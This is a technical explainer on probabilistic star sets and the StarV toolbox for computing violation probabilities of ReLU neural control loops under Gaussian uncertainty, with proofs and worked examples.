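# Probabilistic star sets for verifying neural control loops under Gaussian uncertainty

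## Background: neural control loops, random disturbances and star sets

A probabilistic star set, or ProbStar, is a data structure for working out how likely a system is to violate a safety requirement when a neural network controls it and some of its quantities are random. It combines a polytope, the many-dimensional relative of a polygon, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) probability distribution cut off at bounds the user chooses. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues present a Python toolbox of the same name that propagates these sets through the network and a linear model of the controlled machine, then reports the probability of a violation. That probability rests partly on proof and partly on numerical estimation.

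### A neural control loop

A neural control loop consists of a physical system (the plant) and a neural network that computes the plant's control input from its measured state at each step. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) work through a standard case, an adaptive cruise controller. The car's radar measures the distance to the car in front and the relative speed, and every 0.1 seconds a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the car's acceleration. The driver in front brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds (50 control steps), the gap must not fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. At 30 metres per second, the minimum gap is 52 metres. The gap starts between 59 and 62 metres, so the network has little time to react.

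With a linear plant and random disturbances, such a loop has the form

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k),  u(k) = F(H x(k) + e(k)),

where x(k) is the state of both cars at step k, u(k) is the acceleration command, F is the network, and the matrices A, B and H describe the cars' motion, the effect of the command and what the radar measures. Gaussian uncertainty can enter through the initial state x(0), since nobody knows the exact positions and speeds at the moment of braking. It can enter through the sensor error e(k), and through w(k), which stands for gusts, slopes and imperfect actuators acting on the plant. The initial state is drawn once. The other two bring fresh random numbers at every step, 50 times over in this manoeuvre.

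The NNV study did not include such noise. Tran and colleagues gave each starting position and speed an interval and checked whether any combination led to a violation. With the linear plant, the controller was safe when the front car started at 29 to 30 metres per second and unsafe when it started below 27. They had trained the network on this linear model. When they added a small friction term, which makes the plant nonlinear, the controller was unsafe in every case. Such a verdict applies to a model of the car, and a modest change in the model can reverse it.

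### Yes-or-no answers and probabilities

Qualitative verification determines whether a violation is possible, while quantitative verification determines how probable it is, either as one number or as an interval that contains it. The qualitative answer is informative when quantities are confined to intervals, but mostly uninformative for Gaussian noise, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere. If the noise affects the cars' positions or speeds, every gap has some positive probability, including gaps that mean a collision.

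Suppose that, for two cruise controllers, the smallest margin over the required gap during braking is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that its mean is 6 metres for the first and 2 metres for the second. The first violates the gap requirement about once in a billion manoeuvres and the second about once in 44, but a yes-or-no check shows only that both can violate it. Bounding the noise makes the check more informative, but its result then depends on the bounds. A controller that passes with noise cut off at three standard deviations may fail at four. Tran and colleagues make a similar argument for StarV, and add that sensing and actuation errors are more naturally described by probabilities.

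Both kinds of verification can start from the reachable set, which is the set of all states (or, for a network alone, all outputs) that the system can reach from a given set of starting points. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe states. Computing the whole set is more work than running simulations, but it catches violations that simulations miss. *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017) analysed a 271-variable model of a module of the International Space Station. A search tool ran 2,000 simulations over four and a half hours and found no violation. The reachable-set computation found one that needed a very particular sequence of inputs, and an accurate simulation afterwards confirmed it.

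A verification method is sound if it never wrongly answers "safe", which for a reachability method means that the computed set contains every state the system can reach. It is complete if it also proves safety whenever the system is safe. An exact reachable set gives both properties. An over-approximation, which contains the true set and some extra states, gives only soundness. If it overlaps the unsafe region, the system may not be able to reach any of the states in the overlap, so the method has to answer "unknown". In the NNV study, Tran and colleagues used an exact and an over-approximate method to check one property on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The exact method decided all 45 in 1,371 seconds, while the over-approximate method took 52 seconds and left 16 undecided.

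Soundness always depends on assumptions. For instance, Bak and Duggirala define safety at the instants of a fixed-step simulation, so a violation that begins and ends between two instants does not count. Likewise, a bound on a probability is sound if the true probability cannot lie beyond it under the stated assumptions.

### Star sets

The networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer takes a vector x, computes Wx + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and applies ReLU to each entry. The map from x to Wx + b is an affine map, which is a linear map followed by a shift. A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality, such as all points on one side of a plane. A polytope is a bounded intersection of finitely many half-spaces.

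One can store a polytope as its list of inequalities or as its list of corners, but affine maps are expensive for the first and the number of corners explodes in high dimensions. A star set avoids both. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, the documentation of the NNV tool, gives the definition as

S = { c + Vα : Cα ≤ d }.

The vector c is the centre, and the columns of the matrix V are the generators, which give directions away from the centre. The predicate variables α set how far to move along each generator, and the linear constraints Cα ≤ d, called the predicate, limit α. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that every polytope can be written in this form.

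A small example comes from Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*. A car accelerates at a constant 2 units. Its speed and its position both start somewhere between 2 and 4. Writing speed first and position second, the initial star has

c = (3, 3), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), predicate −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1,

which is a square of side 2. Two time units later the centre has moved to (7, 13). One extra unit of initial speed now means one more unit of speed and two more of position, so the first generator has become (1, 2). An extra unit of initial position is still just that, and the second generator is still (0, 1). The predicate has not changed at all. The square has become a slanted parallelogram with corners (6, 10), (6, 12), (8, 14) and (8, 16). Separate intervals for speed and position would also admit the point (6,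 16), a car that was slowest and yet went farthest. The star excludes it, because the same α₁ governs both coordinates.

If there is a wall at position 15, the car reaches it when 13 + 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 15, or −2α₁ − α₂ ≤ −2. This inequality is added to the predicate as one more row, and a linear program then checks whether the new star is empty. A linear program is an optimisation problem in which a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, if any exist, and can make a linear expression as large as possible. On the original square, the largest value of 2α₁ + α₂ is 3, at α₁ = α₂ = 1. This is more than the 2 needed to reach the wall, so the star is not empty and a collision is possible. The same point gives a counterexample. Putting α = (1, 1) into the initial star gives a car that starts at position 4 with speed 4 and is at position 16 two time units later. With a wall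 at 17, a collision would need 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 4. No point of the square satisfies this, so the star is empty and the car cannot reach the wall by that time.

### Gaussian vectors and truncation

The linear program can find a collision but doesn't give its probability. Calculating that requires a probability distribution over the predicate variables. A Gaussian vector is a list of random variables whose weighted sums are all Gaussian. It is written α ~ N(μ, Σ) and is fully described by its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each variable spreads and how the variables vary together. Applying an affine map to a Gaussian vector gives another Gaussian vector, but applying ReLU does not, because it moves all the probability below zero to exactly zero. A ProbStar therefore keeps the Gaussian distribution on the predicate variables and changes the centre, generators and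 constraints instead.

A truncated Gaussian is a Gaussian whose density is set to zero outside chosen bounds. The input mass p is the probability that the original Gaussian falls inside the bounds, and the tail mass is 1 − p. The density inside the bounds can be left unchanged, so that it integrates to p, or divided by p, so that it integrates to one. The rescaled density is the distribution of α given that α lies within the bounds.

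The accelerating car shows how much this matters. Let α₁ and α₂ be independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so that the bounds at −1 and 1 lie two standard deviations out. Each variable stays inside with probability 0.954, the input mass is 0.911 and the tail mass 0.089. For the wall at position 15, numerical integration gives these chances of a collision:

| Distribution of α₁ and α₂ | Probability of reaching position 15 |
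|---|---|
| Gaussian without any cut | 3.7% |
| Truncated, not rescaled | 1.6% |
| Truncated and rescaled | 1.75% |

More than half of the true collision probability lies in the tails that truncation removes. Without rescaling, the computed probability can never exceed the untruncated one, because truncation leaves out collisions and adds none. Rescaling loses this guarantee, since dividing by p can raise the result above the untruncated probability in other examples.

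The ProbStar literature contains both rescaled and unrescaled versions of the distribution. In *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, Tran (2025) defines the probability of a ProbStar as the chance that α ~ N(μ, Σ) satisfies Cα ≤ d, which is the mass without rescaling, but gives a density with a normalising factor on the same slide. The results that Tran and colleagues publish for StarV use the unrescaled version. For one collision-avoidance network, every output set violates the property and the violation probability is 0.986574. This is exactly the input mass they list, and it agrees with the mass of five independent Gaussians, each cut at three standard deviations. A rescaled distribution would have given 1.

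### From linear systems to StarV

Duggirala and Viswanathan introduced generalised star sets in 2016 for linear systems, where n + 1 simulations are enough to propagate a whole star in n dimensions. Their predicates could have any shape, such as a disc. The slides for that work also use a cruise controller as motivation, but its command is a fixed weighted sum of speed and distance plus a constant, so the whole loop stays linear and one star per time step is enough. In 2017 Bak and Duggirala restricted the predicate to linear constraints, allowed more generators than dimensions, and used the extra ones for bounded disturbances that vary from step to step, in models with up to 10,914 state variables. A ReLU network makes the loop nonlinear, but ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so in 2019 Tran and colleagues split a star in two wherever a neuron's input can have either sign. Their exact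 method was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier exact tool, on the collision-avoidance networks, but in the worst case the number of stars can double with every neuron. NNV extended the approach to control loops in 2020. Tran, Choi and colleagues added the probability distribution in *Quantitative Verification for Neural Networks using ProbStars* (2023), and in 2025 the same line of work produced ProbStarTL, a language for requirements that involve time, and the StarV tool paper. StarV's quantitative methods cover networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU and, in a control loop, linear plants, so they cannot handle the friction term that overturned the verdicts on the cruise controller.

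## What can be proved: affine maps and ReLU splits

A ReLU network only applies affine maps and replaces negative numbers with zero. If both operations can be applied to a ProbStar without error, so can the whole network. The two proofs are short and use a little matrix algebra and the fact that a Gaussian variable with positive variance takes any particular value with probability zero.

### The definition

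A ProbStar consists of a centre c, a generator matrix V, a predicate Cα ≤ d and a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ) over the predicate variables α. Tran writes it as a tuple ⟨c, V, P, N⟩, with P for the predicate and N for the distribution. The first three parts are an ordinary star set. The fourth gives the star X a probability,

Pr(X) = Pr(Cα ≤ d), with α ~ N(μ, Σ),

which is the integral of the Gaussian density over the polytope Cα ≤ d. The bounds that truncate the Gaussian are ordinary rows of C and d.

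Take two independent standard normal variables, α₁ and α₂, cut at −3 and 3. The predicate has four rows, two for each variable. Each variable stays within its bounds with probability 0.9973, so the input mass is 0.9973² = 0.9946. Suppose these variables are the inputs of a small network that computes

y = ReLU(α₁ − 1) + ReLU(α₂ + 0.5),

and that any output y ≥ 2 is unsafe. The input star has centre (0, 0) and the identity matrix as its generators.

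Pr(X) is the probability of drawing an α that satisfies the predicate, so its formula contains C, d, μ and Σ but not c or V, which only map α to the output point c + Vα. Pr(X) can differ from the probability that the network's output lies in the set X, because two stars can contain the same output point even if they come from entirely different draws.

One can rewrite any ProbStar in terms of independent standard normal variables z. If L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ, substituting α = μ + Lz changes the centre to c + Vμ, the generators to VL, and the predicate to CLz ≤ d − Cμ. Any such L works, because a Gaussian vector's distribution depends only on its mean and LLᵀ (lecture notes, Simon Fraser University). Tran's slides give the density in this standardised form. The integral of the density over the region defined by the predicate rarely has a closed formula, but *The Normal Law Under Linear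 Restrictions* (Botev, 2016) gives a simulation method for estimating it. The proofs require only that the integral exists.

### Affine maps

Let a layer compute Wx + b. For any point x = c + Vα of the star,

Wx + b = W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The image of a star under the affine map x ↦ Wx + b is a star with centre Wc + b and generators WV. The same α that produces x also produces its image, so the predicate Cα ≤ d is unchanged, and every point of the new star is the image of some point of the old one. Tran and colleagues stated this as a proposition in 2019, and Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) restated it with a proof in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*. Both works concern stars without probabilities. For probabilistic stars, Pr(X) depends only on C, d, μ and Σ, which an affine map does not change, so the image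 has exactly the same probability as the original.

The equation shows not only that the two sets are equal, but also that each draw of α goes to exactly the point where the layer sends it. If the star described the network's values correctly for each draw before the layer, it therefore does so afterwards too. The algorithm has to preserve this property from the first layer to the last, because the reachable set alone does not determine probabilities. For example, a random number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 has the same range as its square but a different distribution.

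In the small network, the first layer subtracts 1 from α₁ and adds 0.5 to α₂. The centre moves from (0, 0) to (−1, 0.5), the generators remain the identity matrix, and the probability stays at 0.9946.

### The output need not be Gaussian

The network's values need not keep a Gaussian distribution. If an untruncated Gaussian vector X has mean μ and covariance Σ, then MX + ν is Gaussian with mean Mμ + ν and covariance MΣMᵀ, but this rule may not hold once X is truncated. For example, if α₁ and α₂ are each truncated at ±3, their sum lies between −6 and 6. Its density falls to zero at 6, because only one corner of the square gives that value. A Gaussian truncated at 6 would have positive density up to that point, so the sum is not a truncated Gaussian. Horrace (2005), in *Some Results on the Multivariate Truncated Normal Distribution*, derives results on linear transformations for one-sided truncation.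 A ProbStar avoids the problem because it stores only the distribution of α.

An affine map can also produce an output that has no density. Suppose a layer has two neurons and both receive α₁ + α₂. Their values are then always equal, so they lie on the diagonal of the plane. A line has zero area, so any density over the plane integrates to zero on it, and the pair of values therefore has no density. The Simon Fraser notes make the same point for a Gaussian vector confined to a hyperplane. The ProbStar still has probability 0.9946, because the integral is over the square of possible α, not over the plane of neuron values.

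ReLU changes the distribution more drastically. ReLU(α₁ − 1) equals zero whenever α₁ ≤ 1, which happens with probability 0.840 within the bounds. The output therefore has a lump of probability at exactly zero, with the rest spread over positive values. After several layers, the output distribution can have many such lumps and pieces of density. Each piece is still simple on its own, because the output is an affine function of α within one star.

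### Splitting at a ReLU

Let neuron j have the input xⱼ = cⱼ + vⱼα, where vⱼ is the j-th row of V. If xⱼ can be either positive or negative within the star, ReLU acts differently on the two sides, and the algorithm divides the star along the hyperplane xⱼ = 0:

- On the positive half, xⱼ ≥ 0, which is the same as −vⱼα ≤ cⱼ. This inequality becomes a new row of the predicate. ReLU leaves the values unchanged, so c and V stay the same.
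- On the negative half, xⱼ ≤ 0, or vⱼα ≤ −cⱼ. This is again one new row. ReLU replaces xⱼ with zero, so the j-th entry of c and the j-th row of V become zero.

Setting one coordinate to zero is an affine map, so by the previous proof it does not change the probability of the negative half. Both halves keep the parent's distribution N(μ, Σ).

It remains to show that the probabilities of the halves add up to that of the parent. Together the halves cover the parent's polytope, and they overlap only where vⱼα = −cⱼ. The quantity vⱼα is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables, so it is itself Gaussian, with variance vⱼΣvⱼᵀ. If this variance is positive, vⱼα equals −cⱼ with probability zero. The overlap contributes nothing, and

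Pr(parent) = Pr(positive half) + Pr(negative half).

The published algorithms describe the negative half with a strict inequality, xⱼ < 0, which would remove the overlap. However, the predicate Cα ≤ d cannot store a strict inequality, and Tran and colleagues use xⱼ ≤ 0 in the 2019 paper's worked figure. The overlap does not change the reachable set, because both halves set xⱼ to zero on the boundary, and it can change the probability only if the variance vⱼΣvⱼᵀ is zero.

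The common way for this to happen is that every neuron feeding neuron j has been switched off within a star. Then vⱼ = 0, and the input xⱼ is a constant equal to the neuron's bias. If the bias is nonzero, there is nothing to split. If it is zero, every draw lies on the boundary, both closed halves are identical to the parent, and splitting would count the whole probability twice. The algorithm of Tran and colleagues avoids this because it splits only when the lowest possible value of xⱼ is below zero and the highest is above zero, so it never splits on a constant input.

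The second way requires a singular covariance matrix, meaning that some combination of the predicate variables has no randomness. Suppose α₁ and α₂ are perfectly correlated standard normals, so they are always equal, and a neuron receives α₁ − α₂, which is always zero. The predicate only bounds each variable between −3 and 3, so it allows α₁ − α₂ to range from −6 to 6. The range test would therefore allow a split, and each closed half would receive the full probability. The remedy is to standardise first and use no more variables than there are independent sources of randomness. With α₁ = α₂ = z, the neuron's input is 0·z, which is the constant case again. With a nonsingular covariance matrix, vⱼΣvⱼᵀ is zero only when vⱼ is, so the range test is enough.

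### From one layer to the next

The algorithm starts with a list that contains only the input star and processes the network one layer at a time:

1. For every star in the list, replace the centre with Wc + b and the generators with WV.
2. For every neuron of the layer, find the lowest and highest value l and u that its input can take within the star.
3. If l ≥ 0, leave the neuron's value alone. If u ≤ 0, set it to zero. If l < 0 < u, split the star.
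4. Pass all the resulting stars on to the next neuron, and after the last neuron, to the next layer.

Different stars do not interact, so several processor cores can work on them at once, as they do in the 2019 implementation.

Computing l or u exactly requires solving one linear program for each, which minimises or maximises vⱼα subject to Cα ≤ d. To save time, Tran and colleagues have NNV first estimate the range from the separate bounds on the predicate variables. Suppose α₁ and α₂ lie between −3 and 3 and an earlier split has added the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0. For a neuron that receives α₁ + α₂ − 1, the quick estimate ignores the constraint and gives a range from −7 to 5. The linear program includes it and gives −7 to −1, so the neuron is always off and the star needs no split. The estimate always contains the true range, so it can indicate an unnecessary split but never misses a necessary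 one.

An unnecessary split produces an empty half, as do ranges that become outdated within a layer. Suppose the first neuron of a layer receives α₁ − 1, the second receives α₁ − 2, and both inputs can take either sign on the original star. Once the first neuron is off, α₁ ≤ 1, so the second input is at most −1 and the combination "first off, second on" is impossible. A linear program finds no α that satisfies the combined constraints, so the algorithm can delete the star. Keeping it would not change the final probability, because an empty polytope has probability zero, but it could produce more empty stars in later layers.

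After the last layer, the algorithm intersects every output star with the unsafe region. If that region is the polytope Gx ≤ g, it adds the rows GVα ≤ g − Gc to the predicate. For plain stars, the procedure in VeriVITAL's documentation finishes by using a linear program to check whether each intersection is empty. For ProbStars, the algorithm computes the probability of each intersection and adds them up. The sum is correct even if the output stars overlap as sets, because their predicates describe different draws of α. If the unsafe region consists of several overlapping polytopes, however, one draw can fall into two of them and be counted twice.

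Tran and colleagues also recover the exact set of inputs that lead to the outputs in each unsafe star, by combining that star's final predicate with the centre and generators of the original input star. Together, these input sets contain every counterexample. With a distribution on α, each input set has the same probability as its unsafe output star, because the two have the same predicate.

Induction over layers and neurons shows that the final stars describe the network's output for every draw within the bounds, and that their probabilities sum to the input mass. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. StarV uses the solvers Gurobi and GLPK, which normally work with rounded numbers and small tolerances, so its results match the theorem only up to numerical error.

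### How many stars

Tran and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a network with N neurons produces 2ᴺ stars, and verification requires solving one feasibility problem per star. Each problem has as many variables as the input star and at most N more constraints than the input star and the safety requirement combined. The fixed number of variables helps ProbStars because the integral in Pr(Cα ≤ d) keeps the same dimension however deep the network is.

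Geometry usually keeps the count well below 2ᴺ. In a space of m dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The first layer can divide the input space into at most 2,369,936 regions, whereas 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. Within each region the next layer's inputs are again affine functions of the same five variables, so the same limit applies to every further layer. Six layers give a ceiling of about 2 × 10³⁸, against 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰. This is still hopeless as a guarantee of running time, but most neurons keep one sign over most of a small input set. For one of these networks, Tran and colleagues report that StarV's exact method produced 376,352 output stars.

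### A network with two neurons

The small network reaches its worst case. The inputs α₁ − 1 and α₂ + 0.5 depend on different variables and can each take either sign, so two splits produce four nonempty stars.

| Active neurons | Constraints added | Output y | Probability | Unsafe draws | Unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | α₁ ≥ 1, α₂ ≥ −0.5 | α₁ + α₂ − 0.5 | 0.1086 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 2.5 | 0.0281 |
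| First only | α₁ ≥ 1, α₂ ≤ −0.5 | α₁ − 1 | 0.0483 | α₁ = 3 | 0 |
| Second only | α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ ≥ −0.5 | α₂ + 0.5 | 0.5797 | α₂ ≥ 1.5 | 0.0550 |
| Neither | α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ ≤ −0.5 | 0 | 0.2580 | none | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.9946 | | 0.0831 |

Because α₁ and α₂ are independent, the probability of each star is a product of two one-dimensional probabilities. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For the star in which only the second neuron is active, the factors are Φ(1) − Φ(−3) = 0.8400 and Φ(3) − Φ(−0.5) = 0.6901. The four products add up to 0.9946, which is the input mass, as the proof requires.

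The unsafe part of that star is also a rectangle. It has probability 0.8400 × (Φ(3) − Φ(1.5)) = 0.8400 × 0.0655 = 0.0550. When both neurons are active, the boundary α₁ + α₂ = 2.5 runs diagonally and cuts a triangle of safe draws off the star's rectangle. The unsafe part is the four-sided figure that remains, and the product rule no longer applies. One has to integrate over α₁:

∫ φ(a) [Φ(3) − Φ(2.5 − a)] da, from a = 1 to a = 3,

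where φ is the standard normal density. Numerical integration gives 0.0281. The total unsafe probability is 0.083, about two thirds of which comes from draws where the second neuron alone pushes the output over the limit.

The output ranges overlap heavily. y runs from 0 to 5.5 when both neurons are active, from 0 to 3.5 when only the second is active, and from 0 to 2 when only the first is active. An output of 1 therefore belongs to three of the stars, but the sum does not count any draw twice.

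With only the first neuron active, the largest possible output is exactly 2, at α₁ = 3. A linear program finds this point and so detects a non-empty intersection with the unsafe region. This star alone would lead a qualitative check to classify the network as unsafe, which is correct because y = 2 counts as unsafe and the input is possible. However, the star contributes zero to the unsafe probability, so a non-empty intersection doesn't imply a positive probability.

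Adding a third neuron that computes ReLU(y − 1) splits three of the four stars, each along a different line: α₁ + α₂ = 1.5 when both earlier neurons are active, α₁ = 2 when only the first is, and α₂ = 0.5 when only the second is. When neither is active, y − 1 is always −1, so the fourth star does not split and the result is seven stars instead of eight. If the third neuron computed ReLU(y) instead, its input in the fourth star would be exactly zero. Splitting that star by mistake would count its probability of 0.2580 twice and raise the total to 1.2526, so comparing the total with the input mass is a useful check on an implementation.

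Neither proof relies on the cuts at ±3. For plain stars, Antal and colleagues note that the exact steps are the same when the input set is unbounded, though their implementation does not support such sets. Without bounds, the same four stars give an unsafe probability of 0.0858, and the star with only the first neuron active now contributes 0.0004 of it.

### Other piecewise linear activations

The splitting argument works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. LeakyReLU returns x for positive inputs and γx for negative ones, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Antal and colleagues split the star at xⱼ = 0 as for ReLU, but on the negative half they multiply the j-th entry of c and the j-th row of V by γ instead of setting them to zero. The probabilities add up for the same reason as before. LeakyReLU never maps a range of inputs to one value, so it does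 not concentrate probability at a single value as ReLU can.

Satlin, the saturating linear function, returns 0 below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. It has two corners, so a neuron can divide a star into three:

- The lower star gains the constraint xⱼ ≤ 0, and its value becomes 0.
- The middle star gains xⱼ ≥ 0 and xⱼ ≤ 1 and keeps its value.
- The upper star gains xⱼ ≥ 1. The j-th row of V becomes zero and the j-th entry of c becomes 1.

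Neighbouring stars overlap only where xⱼ = 0 or xⱼ = 1. If xⱼ has positive variance, both events have probability zero, so the three stars' probabilities add up to the parent's. If xⱼ is constant, the algorithm applies the piece that contains its value and does not split. The worst case rises from 2ᴺ stars to 3ᴺ. The same proof works for satlins, the symmetric version with corners at −1 and 1. StarV's quantitative analysis covers satlin and satlins along with ReLU and LeakyReLU.

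Antal and colleagues also treat the unit step, whose two pieces have different values at the boundary. This difference does not affect the probabilities as long as the neuron's input has positive variance. But if the input is constant and lies exactly at the boundary, the result depends on which value the network assigns there, so the algorithm has to use the same value.

Smooth functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent have no straight pieces, so they cannot be split into finitely many affine maps. StarV handles both in qualitative verification, where an over-approximation is enough for a sound answer, but its quantitative methods do not cover them.

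### Why the one-piece relaxation does not carry over

For plain stars there is a much cheaper alternative to splitting. When a neuron's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the over-approximate method of Tran and colleagues introduces a new predicate variable β for the neuron's output and encloses the graph of ReLU in a triangle:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ xⱼ, β ≤ u(xⱼ − l)/(u − l).

The star gains one variable and three constraints and remains a single star. A network with N neurons adds at most N variables and 3N constraints. Antal and colleagues point out that no convex set with linear constraints can enclose the function more tightly.

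The difficulty for ProbStars is that β has bounds but no distribution. (This is an inference from the definition of Pr(X), not a result from the StarV papers.) The original variables have a Gaussian distribution that describes uncertainty about the input. The neuron's true output is max(0, xⱼ), so it is fixed once α is known. The analyst introduces β to avoid tracking that output exactly, and nothing in the problem determines a distribution for β. Without a joint distribution for α and β, Pr(Cα ≤ d) is undefined for the enlarged predicate.

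Giving β its own standard normal distribution would make the formula computable but wrong. A draw would count only if β fell inside the triangle, so the probability of the complete star would drop below the input mass even before any safety constraint was applied.

In the small network, the first neuron's input ranges from −4 to 2 and the second's from −2.5 to 3.5. The relaxation introduces β₁ and β₂ with upper limits (α₁ + 3)/3 and 7(α₂ + 3)/12, and the output becomes y = β₁ + β₂. At the most likely input, α = (0, 0), the true output is 0.5, but the relaxed star allows anything from 0.5 to 2.75. Whether this input counts as unsafe (y ≥ 2) therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of values for β₁ and β₂. If both always take their lowest permitted values, they reproduce ReLU exactly and the unsafe probability is 0.083. If both always take their highest values, y ≥ 2 whenever 4α₁ + 7α₂ ≥ −9,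 and the probability is about 0.86. Other distributions for β₁ and β₂ give probabilities in between.

The higher figure is still a sound upper bound within the truncated input set. It is the probability of drawing an α for which some permitted β leads to an unsafe output, and computing it requires no distribution for β. A quantitative method could compute such bounds by eliminating the extra variables before integrating, but in this example the bound is already about ten times the true value after two neurons. StarV's approximate quantitative mode saves work by filtering instead. It keeps the exact splits and drops intermediate stars whose probability is below a user-set threshold.

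## Closing the loop: how noise variables accumulate over time

If the plant in a control loop is linear and only the initial state is random, the star sets keep the same predicate variables at every step. If random disturbances also arrive at every step, each one adds its own variables, so both the stars and the list of stars grow over time.

### One step without noise

Let the plant be x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), with the control u(k) = F(H x(k)), and let the current state lie in the star c + Vα with Cα ≤ d. The network receives H x(k), which is a star with centre Hc and generators HV. The ReLU splits turn it into a list of control stars. On the j-th of them,

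u(k) = cⱼ + Vⱼα, with Cⱼα ≤ dⱼ.

The new predicate contains every row of Cα ≤ d and the rows that the splits added. Only the draws that satisfy it lead to this formula for the control, so the plant update has to use the same draws:

x(k+1) = (Ac + Bcⱼ) + (AV + BVⱼ)α, with Cⱼα ≤ dⱼ.

Each control star produces one state star, which goes back into the network at the next step. This recursion comes from *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019), which proves by induction over the steps that it gives the exact reachable set. The stars in that paper have no probabilities. With a Gaussian distribution on α, the probabilities of the new stars add up to that of the old one, because affine maps and ReLU splits preserve probability.

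The recursion is exact only because the state and the control are functions of the same α. Consider a loop with a single state and a controller with a single neuron,

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5 ReLU(x(k)),

which halves positive states and leaves negative ones alone. Let x(0) be standard normal, cut at −3 and 3. After one step the state lies between −3 and 1.5. Suppose an analysis stores only two separate facts, that x(0) lies between −3 and 3 and that the control ReLU(x(0)) lies between 0 and 3. It then has to allow x(0) = −3 together with a control of 3, which never happens, and the range for the next state becomes −4.5 to 3. The lower end falls by another 1.5 at every step. After ten steps the computed range is −18 to 3, although this loop never takes a state below −3.

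The same error makes the probabilities wrong. If x(0) and the control were independent, each with its correct distribution, x(1) would exceed 1.5 with probability 0.049, but the true probability within the cuts is zero.

Tran and colleagues encountered this problem in an emergency braking system. The controller, a neural network, computes a braking force from the plant's two states, the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts the braking force and the speed into an acceleration. Its two inputs are strongly related because the controller computed the force partly from the speed. Polyhedron and interval methods lose this relation, and both gave uselessly wide sets after two steps for a car that started 97 to 97.5 metres from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The exact star method ran for 50 steps without this error.

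### A fresh disturbance at every step

Now add a disturbance w(k) = Gη to the plant, where η is a vector of q Gaussian variables with covariance Ση and the matrix G describes how they affect the state. Its cuts are linear constraints Dη ≤ f. The disturbance is independent of everything that happened before, so none of the existing variables can represent it. The star needs q new ones:

- The generators AV + BVⱼ gain the columns of G on the right.
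- The variables become (α, η).
- The predicate keeps the rows Cⱼα ≤ dⱼ and gains the rows Dη ≤ f.
- The covariance becomes block-diagonal, with Σ in one block, Ση in the other and zeros elsewhere. The zeros express independence.

If the disturbance has a nonzero mean, the mean vector of the variables gets longer in the same way.

At this point no constraint links α and η, so the probability of the new star is the product Pr(Cⱼα ≤ dⱼ) · Pr(Dη ≤ f). This holds only until the next pass through the network, when a split can add a constraint that contains both α and η.

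Sensor errors change the order of operations, because the variables for the error e(k) must be added to the star before the network runs, since e(k) affects the network's input. Their generator entries are zero for the state, because a wrong radar reading does not move the car, and nonzero for the network's input. After the network runs, the control depends on these variables, and the next state depends on them through the control.

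Real gusts often last longer than a tenth of a second, which makes successive disturbances correlated. The representation can handle this with nonzero covariances between the blocks. One can also keep the covariance block-diagonal by treating the gust as an additional state of the plant that decays slowly and receives a small independent disturbance at every step.

### Two steps worked out

With noise, the loop with one neuron becomes

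x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5 ReLU(x(k)) + 0.1 w(k),

where x(0), w(0) and w(1) are independent standard normal variables, each cut at −3 and 3. The initial star has one variable and probability 0.9973.

In the first step, the neuron splits the star at x(0) = 0. The next state is x(1) = 0.5x(0) + 0.1w(0) if x(0) ≥ 0, and x(1) = x(0) + 0.1w(0) if x(0) ≤ 0. Each of the two resulting stars has two variables and a rectangular predicate, and its probability is 0.4987 × 0.9973 = 0.4973.

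In the second step the neuron's input is x(1), which can take either sign on both stars. On the star with x(0) ≥ 0, the split is at 0.5x(0) + 0.1w(0) = 0, or w(0) = −5x(0). This is a slanted line in the plane of x(0) and w(0), so the new constraint ties the initial state to the first disturbance. On the star with x(0) ≤ 0 the line is w(0) = −10x(0). After the second disturbance has joined, there are four stars with three variables each:

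| x(0) | Constraint from the second split | x(2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | w(0) ≥ −5x(0) | 0.25x(0) + 0.05w(0) + 0.1w(1) | 0.4650 |
| ≥ 0 | w(0) ≤ −5x(0) | 0.5x(0) + 0.1w(0) + 0.1w(1) | 0.0310 |
| ≤ 0 | w(0) ≥ −10x(0) | 0.5x(0) + 0.05w(0) + 0.1w(1) | 0.0156 |
| ≤ 0 | w(0) ≤ −10x(0) | x(0) + 0.1w(0) + 0.1w(1) | 0.4803 |

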